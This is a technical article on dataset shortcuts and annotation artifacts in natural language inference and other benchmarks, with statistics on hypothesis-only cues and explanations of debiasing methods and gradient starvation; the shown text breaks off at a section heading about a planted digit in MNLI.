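# Dataset shortcuts and annotation artifacts in language models, and debiasing methods that need no bias labels

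## Basic concepts of dataset shortcuts and bias labels

In natural language processing, a dataset shortcut is a rule that lets a model predict a dataset's labels correctly without doing the intended task. Language datasets often contain accidental regularities, such as a word that appears mostly under one label, and models trained on them learn to rely on these. Such a model scores well on test data from the same source but fails where the regularity no longer holds. Debiasing methods try to reduce this reliance. Early methods needed a researcher to specify the regularity. Since about 2020, some methods have needed neither this nor annotations of which training examples contain the regularity.

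### A label that needs no premise

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. A system answers *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The answer is contradiction because she is selling them. The same premise also has an entailment hypothesis, that at least three people are on the dock, and a neutral one, that she sells the sticks to support her family, which the premise neither confirms nor rules out.

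The label is easy to guess even without the premise, because in data of this kind negation is far more common in contradictions than in other examples. A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" would get this item right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes this rule as one a model might learn. If the same premise is paired with "The woman is not alone", the rule still gives contradiction, but the correct label is entailment because she is talking to two men.

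Here the word "not" is a *cue*, a surface feature of the input, such as a word, a length or an overlap between two sentences, that predicts the label in a given dataset. An *annotation artifact* is a cue that entered the dataset through the way people wrote, selected or labelled its examples. A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned that relies on a cue and not on the intended task. A *counterexample* is an example on which following the cue gives the wrong label, like "The woman is not alone".

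Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give a similar formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A correlation between the target and a feature that is not relevant to the intended task is spurious, and a shortcut exists once a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the user intends. Their running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a spurious feature only because the user wants the classifier to go by the bird; a user who wanted to classify by habitat would count the background as relevant. They also separate correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from correlations that data collection creates. Annotation artifacts come from data collection, since nothing about English makes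 a sentence containing "not" conflict with the sentence before it.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any single example incorrect. The problem is how often a cue occurs with a particular label across the dataset. Some cues also have a meaning that bears on the label. In the dataset that the bamboo item comes from, "animal" in a hypothesis predicts entailment, apparently because workers generalised from "dog" in the premise, and a dog is an animal.

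### What "bias" means here

Much of the literature calls cues "biases", hence the term "debiasing". Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (NLU is natural language understanding), observe that papers often use "bias" to mean different things, and adopt the notion of *label bias*. Label bias is present when $p(y \mid c)$, the probability of label $y$ given input feature $c$, differs substantially between the training and test data. This definition does not involve social unfairness, so it covers a model that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction, which is unfair to nobody, unlike a credit-scoring system that relies on race.

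Both senses apply when the cue is a mention of a group of people. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of certain demographic identities correlate with toxicity. A model trained in the usual way then does badly on non-toxic comments that mention, say, a religion. Technically this is the same problem as the "not" example, and Steinmann and colleagues argue that methods for one problem largely carry over to the other, even where the reasons for removing the correlation differ. Testing can be different, however, because a social pattern may hold in the world as well as in the training sample, and in that case even a perfectly representative test set will not expose a model that relies on it.

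### Training sets and challenge sets

Five English datasets recur in this work. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, is the source of the bamboo item. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built its 570,152 sentence pairs on photo captions. MNLI, or MultiNLI, from Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of speech and writing. For the fact verification dataset FEVER, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, altered Wikipedia sentences to make 185,445 claims, and a system has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether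 the two mean the same thing. SQuAD, from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, has more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a segment of the passage.

The ordinary test set for each of these datasets comes from the same collection effort as the training data. It is *in-distribution*, so the cues predict the label there too. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes the goal of debiasing as training on examples from $P^{train}(x,y)$ and achieving high accuracy on a test set from $P^{test}(x,y)$. For the study of shortcuts, data are *out-of-distribution* when the relation between cue and label has changed. New subject matter alone does not necessarily change that relation. MNLI has a "mismatched" test set with five genres absent from training, but workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way, and a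 classifier that receives only the hypothesis does almost as well there as on the familiar genres.

A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier that gets only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise or the claim without the evidence. If it performs better than chance, that part may well contain cues to the label. The baseline cannot detect cues that depend on both parts, such as the number of words they share.

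A *challenge set* is a test set on which a model relying on a particular cue gives wrong answers. The usual challenge set for MNLI is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates to test for reliance on word overlap. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but does not entail it. The cue gives the right answer on half of the 30,000 examples and the wrong answer on the other half, where the models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI mostly failed.

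PAWS plays the same role for QQP. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, counted roughly 1,000 pairs in QQP whose two questions use exactly the same words, and only 20% of these pairs are not paraphrases. They therefore made high-overlap pairs that include both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, partly by swapping words, which turns "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York".

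In FEVER, phrases like "did not" tend to appear in refuted claims. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, 2019) built FEVER-Symmetric to remove such cues. They took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote for each a second pair with the same label but contrary facts. For example, the original claim that Aristotle spent time in Athens is supported by evidence that he joined Plato's Academy, and the new claim that he did not visit Athens is supported by invented evidence that he never went. Swapping the evidence gives two more pairs, both refuted. The full set has 956 pairs, and each claim appears once under each label, so the claim alone does not predict the label.

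In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages, creating what is known as Adversarial SQuAD. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. In the added sentence, a quarterback named Jeff Dean wears jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had correctly answered John Elway changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the sentence was added.

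The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI consist of the existing test items that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Selecting items this way takes little work, but the subsets still contain cues. For example, if all the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the word occurs mostly under the other two labels and becomes a cue against contradiction.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

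For an input $x$ and $K$ possible labels, a classifier computes $K$ real numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 2 for contradiction give probabilities of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79.

The *cross-entropy* loss on one example is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. If contradiction is correct in the case above, the loss is 0.24; if entailment is, the loss is 2.24. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

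$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

Every example has the same weight in this average, whether or not a cue gives its label away.

Many debiasing methods train two models. The *main model* is the one that is meant to be robust, and it works alone at test time. The *biased model* is a helper that relies on cues and steers the main model during training; papers also call it a bias-only model, a weak learner or a shallow model. The best-known way of combining them is a *product of experts* (PoE), which multiplies the two models' class probabilities and renormalises. Writing $p$ for the main model's probabilities and $b$ for the biased model's,

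$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

Training then applies cross-entropy to $\hat p$ in place of $p$. A *learned-mixin* is a product of experts in which the model learns how much weight to give the biased model on each example: $\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + g(x)\log b)$. When $g(x)=1$ this is the plain product, and when $g(x)=0$ the biased model has no effect.

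Other methods change the data rather than the loss. *Adversarial filtering* removes or replaces examples whose labels a helper model predicts too easily, and *AFLite* is its lightweight version.

### Three levels of knowledge about the cue

Debiasing methods differ in what researchers must know before training. Often, a researcher names the cue in advance. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), which introduced the learned-mixin, trains a bias-only model on a known cue, trains the main model in combination with it, and evaluates on an out-of-domain test set. Product of experts was also first used for debiasing with cues that researchers had already identified. Neither technique was label-free at that point, because researchers used their knowledge of the cue to choose the biased model's inputs.

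A *bias label* provides more detailed knowledge by marking which cue an example contains or which cue-and-label group it belongs to. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with negation present or absent. Negation counted as present if the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Bias labels depend on how someone defines the cue, so they can miss examples that contain it. This list omits "not", for instance, so the bamboo hypothesis would count as having no negation.

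Groups let researchers measure *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, too few to affect the average much. With standard training, BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then used the labels directly with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Group DRO hardly helped when the model was trained to convergence, because the model already fitted nearly every training example in every group. With early stopping, it reached 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for standard training stopped at the same point.

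Researchers still use the same six groups. *UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on them for a range of methods, and BERT with standard training scores 62.1%. The hardest group in that evaluation, neutral pairs with negation, has only 87 examples. A single answer therefore changes the score by more than a percentage point, so small differences in worst-group accuracy are not very reliable.

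Once a cue has been named, labelling the examples takes little extra work if a word match can produce the labels. For toxic comments, however, someone has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions, which is expensive.

Debiasing without bias labels starts with neither a named cue nor group labels on the training examples. Utama and colleagues call a bias unknown when the available information about it is too imprecise for existing methods to identify the affected examples. They obtained the biased model for product of experts automatically, so the method could run without a named cue.

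A debiasing method described as needing no bias labels may still use them for validation. Liu and colleagues train one model, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, and use no group labels in either round. The method also requires choosing how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors. Liu and colleagues made these choices by worst-group error on a small validation set with group labels, and they found those labels essential. Labelling this set takes far less work than labelling a whole training set, but whoever does it has to know what the cue is.

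## How benchmark construction puts cues into the data

### The SNLI writing task

Most of the known cues in SNLI come from the writing task that Bowman and colleagues gave to about 2,500 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, a worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became its entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses.

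This design was reasonable because asking for one sentence per label keeps the labels equally common, and tying both sentences to the same photo makes clear what they refer to. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of one sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event, and earlier datasets often left unclear whether two sentences did.

The instructions contained one example, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true caption was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch", with the explanation that dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

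People who have to write such sentences for many captions will look for a formula. Gururangan and colleagues inferred several formulas from the words in the finished dataset. To write a true caption, workers apparently made the original vaguer. They replaced "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", turned exact numbers into "some" or "at least", and left out whether a person was a man or a woman. Sometimes they seem to have just deleted words, since 8.8% of entailment hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. For a caption that might be true, they added something the original didn't settle, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they could negate the original or name an activity that rules out the one in the photo, such as sleeping, which rules out nearly everything people do in photos. "Cat" is common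 in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

These recipes affect length too. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailment hypotheses have seven or fewer.

The worked example may have encouraged some of this. Its entailed caption contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs, while its neutral caption adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. That is plausible but hard to confirm from SNLI alone, since there is no comparison group of workers who didn't see the same example.

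Quality control did not catch these cues. Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. But this only checks whether each pair has the right label, so a contradiction that starts with "nobody" passes easily, however many others start the same way. Workers could also read a warning against reusing one sentence for many captions, but it did not address using the same formula to write different sentences.

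### What a classifier can tell from the hypothesis alone

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$ by counting:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

In SNLI, a word unrelated to the label would appear with each of the three labels about one third of the time. In one count of SNLI hypotheses, "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Tall" appeared in neutral hypotheses 93% of the time, and "instrument" appeared in entailments 90% of the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reported that the word pairs "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only in contradictions. It attributes this to how easy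 it is to turn "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool".

Each cue word appears in only a small share of the data. "Because", one of the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis in MultiNLI, occurs in only 4.1% of neutral hypotheses. But a classifier can combine many such words. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier that represents a text by the words and word pairs it contains, on hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

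Poliak and colleagues did the same with InferSent, a neural sentence encoder, on ten datasets whose hypotheses came from different sources. People wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues call five other datasets "judged" because researchers assembled the sentence pairs mostly by automatic means and people only labelled them. The remaining three are "recast", meaning that software converted them from datasets for other tasks.

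| Dataset | Origin | Size | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | written | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
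| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The largest gain is on SNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but software can introduce cues too. FN+ contains hypotheses in which a program replaced a word, often producing nonsense like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of its hypotheses by hand. Of those the classifier correctly labeled entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled not entailed. In SPR, many hypotheses, such as one stating that experts were sentient, are instead true whatever the premise says, so a classifier can get them right from general knowledge.

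The four datasets without any gain are also the four smallest, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn from. MPE's cues do seem weaker, judging by word counts, since "woman", one of its most predictive words, goes with contradiction only 55% of the time. SICK may contain strong cues that the classifier missed. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap predicted its labels well, and a classifier that doesn't see the premise can't measure overlap.

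### Annotator bias as rejection sampling

A strong cue such as "nobody" is easy to spot, but most words correlate only weakly with a label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for when such a correlation counts as an artifact. It defines a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, and $x_i = 1$ when word $i$ occurs, this means $p(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = 1/2$ for every word, and only combinations of words determine the label.

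Gardner and colleagues then model how people introduce bias into such a task. A person draws an example from the unbiased distribution. If it contains word $i$ and has label $y=0$, the person rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. The person keeps all other examples. The model approximates the outcome, in which a word appears less often under one label than it should, rather than the way people write sentences.

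Let $f$ be the share of unbiased examples that contain the word. A draw has the word and label 1 with probability $f/2$, and the person keeps it. A draw has the word and label 0 with probability $f/2$, and the person keeps a fraction $1-r$ of these. The probability of rejecting a draw and starting again is therefore $fr/2$, which gives

$$p_b(y{=}1, x_i{=}1) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,p_b(y{=}1, x_i{=}1) = \frac{f}{2-fr}$$

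$$p_b(x_i{=}1) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,p_b(x_i{=}1) = \frac{f(2-r)}{2-fr}$$

where $p_b$ is a probability in the biased dataset. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$p_b(y{=}1 \mid x_i{=}1) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The frequency $f$ cancels, so rare and common words with the same $r$ are equally skewed. The result is 0.5 without rejection and approaches 1 as $r$ approaches 1.

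In an actual dataset with $n$ occurrences of the word, the observed proportion $\hat p$ varies around this value with variance $(1-r)/((2-r)^2 n)$. The test asks how surprising $\hat p$ would be if $r$ were zero:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}, \qquad p_0 = \tfrac12$$

Suppose $r = 0.2$, so that the person rejects one in five examples that contain the word and have label 0. The expected proportion with label 1 is then $1/1.8 \approx 0.556$. Gardner and colleagues use a significance level of 0.01, but testing 28,000 words at that level would flag about 280 by chance alone. They therefore divide the level by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold for $z$ from 2.33 to about 4.96. The expected $z$ is $2\sqrt n \times 0.0556$, which reaches the threshold at about 2,000 occurrences, where the test has roughly an even chance of flagging the word. A 95% chance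 requires about 3,500 occurrences.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the skew. As $n$ grows, $\hat p$ converges to 0.556, not 0.5. In the example, the expected $z$ rises from 1.1 at 100 occurrences to 5.0 at 2,000 and 11.1 at 10,000, although the skew stays the same. Larger datasets therefore show more artifacts without being more biased. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a random sample of 24% of the training data had far fewer flagged words than the full training set. The sample was no less biased, because random sampling does not change the expected proportions.

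By the same arithmetic, a flagged word may be nearly useless as a cue. For a word that occurs 200,000 times, the test can detect an $r$ of about 0.02, which corresponds to a proportion of 0.505. On SNLI, where $p_0$ is one third, the words with the highest $z$ for neutral are "for" and "to", which are much weaker cues than "nobody".

Gardner and colleagues argue that such words still influence models. They tested an SNLI-trained ALBERT model, a small relative of BERT, on single words, giving it each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as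 they acknowledge, so the effect within full sentences could differ.

Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ. Individual word preferences can cancel out, but adding annotators doesn't remove a preference they all share. A shared example can create such a preference, and all 2,500 SNLI workers were given the same one, about dogs in a field.

### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

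Besides proposing a test, Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can also write that a film was not amazing or use the word sarcastically. They accept that the correlation is useful for simply sorting reviews, but it becomes a problem when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

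Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together two different properties. A word is *informative* if knowing that it is present changes the label's probabilities. A label is *invariant* to a word if replacing the word would not change the label. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" are informative in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

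Eisenstein illustrates this with a small artificial grammar in which each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose reviewers have no preference between foods, half the sentences are positive, and 10% of sentences contain a negation regardless of sentiment. Positive adjectives then occur in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"), so "delicious" predicts positive sentiment nine times out of ten even though the reviewers are unbiased. For every part of the sentence to be uninformative about sentiment, reviewers would have to use negation exactly half the time under both labels. A realistic grammar would add many more such conditions, so words that carry no information about the label should be very rare.

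I find this convincing against the strict claim. A significant z-test result doesn't distinguish "pizza" from "amazing"; that takes some knowledge of the task. Eisenstein suggests focusing on words that help predict the label even though changing them doesn't change it.

Negation words can be necessary for predicting a label without being sufficient. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", a reader can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. The paper describes features by two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature in an example that has it. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an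 example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model should use it, but never on its own.

The correlation between "not" and contradiction therefore has two sources, the word's meaning and the workers' habits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions, which suggests that the habits are the main source. The strict criterion also suits NLI better than film reviews. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence alone can reasonably be expected to reveal little about the label, whereas a review's sentiment has to come from its words.

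Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question why Gardner and colleagues' criterion should stop at single words. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so the set meets the criterion. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would prevent this, but in a set of two-word reviews it would leave nothing to learn. They add that some correlations are worth learning as defaults even though context can override them, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

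### Datasets written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write the examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested how this affects SNLI. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b essentially the same instructions as the original workers, including the example with the dogs, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They trained BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. BERT was right on 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% of Llama's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of the human ones.

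The models seem to follow the same patterns as people when writing hypotheses, but more rigidly. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on the human test set. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Some of the words that predict a label come from the example in the prompt, such as "There" for entailment in GPT-4's hypotheses and "catch" for neutral in Llama's. This lends some support to the idea that the same example had primed the human workers.

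Checking the labels would not have revealed these cues. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they inspected and 92.7% of the SNLI labels, so the GPT-4 dataset scored slightly higher on label agreement even though its cues were stronger.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, also restricted a simple classifier to the ten most informative words. Its accuracy still exceeded 60% on each of the model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. They note that the comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because three models replaced a large pool of workers, the study used only one prompt, and a model that handles each premise separately can't follow the advice not to repeat itself. These conditions are, however, realistic for generating data cheaply. Gardner and colleagues' point about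 annotators suggests that the gap is so large because thousands of people have partly different habits, whereas a single model has one set.

Those models date from 2023. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader audit, covering 14 benchmarks. Its classifier uses only six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negation words. Results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. SNLI scored 0.591 and MultiNLI 0.641. TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, scored 0.715, mostly because of negation, though a negative answer is often the natural reply to a misconception.

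The two highest scores came from benchmarks with model-written text. HaluEval QA, which tests whether systems can recognise made-up answers, reached 0.973. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same length cue. MedHallu, at 0.821, pairs conclusions from medical papers with false answers written by a model, so any difference in style between the papers and the model is a cue to the label.

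These scores are a lower limit on what a model could exploit. The audit's six features don't capture words like "sleeping" or "cat", so SNLI looks fairly clean even though classifiers given only the hypothesis get about 70% of it right.

Namjoo and colleagues also had a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a true and a false answer to each of 131 factual questions, and told it to disregard length, negation and hedging. A six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA picked the true answer 59.5% of the time. When they instead trained it on a version of TruthfulQA without the most revealing pairs, it picked the true answer 67.9% of the time. The set is small, but the true and false answers evidently still differed somewhat in surface form.

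Not every new dataset shows the problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) for two 27-billion-parameter models based on Google's Gemma. The models score between 21 and 29 when given only the hypothesis, and between 77 and 88 when also given the premise. Random guessing would score 33.3. Scoring below chance does not quite prove that the data is clean. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" gets 16.7, so the low scores could mean that the models mostly gave the same answer. Training a classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses, as was done for SNLI, would be a stricter test.

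## Why training picks up the cue and where the model then fails

A cue in a dataset does harm only when a model relies on it, and standard training makes that reliance likely. Learning a rule that is right on most examples lowers the average loss quickly. As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks, so further training does little to teach the model a harder feature that would also work on the remaining examples.

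### An example with two features

Logistic regression with two features shows the effect. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The cue $x_1$ equals $y$ on a fraction $q$ of the examples and $-y$ on the rest, which are the counterexamples. The intended feature $x_2 = ay$, with $a = 0.2$, always has the right sign but is small. It represents a feature that a network can't yet extract clearly. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ is the margin. The margin is $w_1 + aw_2$ when the cue is right and $-w_1 + aw_2$ on a counterexample.

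The gradient on each example is proportional to $r = 1/(1+e^{m})$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Write $r_+$ for its value where the cue is right and $r_-$ for its value on counterexamples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_1 = q\,r_+ - (1-q)\,r_-, \qquad \Delta w_2 = a\,[\,q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-\,].$$

Both weights start at zero, so $r$ is 0.5 on every example. If the cue is right on 90% of examples, the first step adds 0.4 to $w_1$ and 0.1 to $w_2$. After ten steps, the cue contributes 1.65 to the margin and the intended feature contributes 0.12. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, but on counterexamples the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.18.

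To see how much gradient is left for the intended feature, suppose that $w_2$ is still zero when $w_1$ reaches its best value. At that point $\Delta w_1 = 0$, which happens when $r_+ = 1-q$ and $r_- = q$, and so

$$\Delta w_2 = 2a\,q(1-q).$$

At the start $\Delta w_2$ was $a/2$. The remaining gradient is $4q(1-q)$ times that, which is 36% for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 4% for one that is right 99% of the time. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the counterexamples, even though they make up only 10% or 1% of the data.

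If some training examples contradict the cue, the intended feature eventually outweighs it, because only the intended feature can bring the loss to zero. This starts after about 250 steps if the cue is right 90% of the time, and after roughly 4,000 steps if it is right 99% of the time. Without counterexamples, $w_2$ always equals $a\,w_1$, so the cue contributes 25 times as much to the margin as the intended feature, however long training lasts.

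Unlike this small model, a large network can also memorise individual training examples. Steinmann and colleagues point out that overparameterised models may memorise the examples on which the shortcut fails, and those examples then no longer push the model towards the relevant features.

### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term *gradient starvation* for frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. In their setting, every example of a class contains one feature, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Suppose training stops once the model assigns at least probability $c$ to the correct label on every example of the class. For a small network and under strong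 assumptions about the data, they prove that the model's confidence on an example with only the second feature is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{c}{1-c}}}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9999$ this is 72%. A model with 72% confidence still gives the right answer, but a contrary cue could easily change it. They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dog photographs and darkening all the cat photographs. It classified similarly altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing.

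*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger reduces what the model learns about feature $j$. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy loss with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their parameters. It also proposes a remedy that requires no knowledge of the cue, called spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits in place of large weights. Starvation is not always harmful, however. If the dominant feature works equally well on the test data, ignoring weaker features can protect a model from overfitting.

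A related idea, *simplicity bias*, is that networks tend to learn the simplest of several features that predict the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. They built 50-dimensional data in which every coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but one needs only a single straight cut, while each of the others has several alternating bands of positive and negative examples. The trained networks used only the simple coordinate. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 others had no effect. The networks could learn the banded coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy with the simple one removed.

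In another experiment, the simple coordinate was only 95% predictive, while the banded ones were perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and scored about 95%. This reliance on the simpler feature is stronger than in the logistic example, where the better feature eventually takes over.

These datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in real data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of earlier work and offer a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. For language models, the evidence has to come from experiments on text.

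### A planted digit in MNLI

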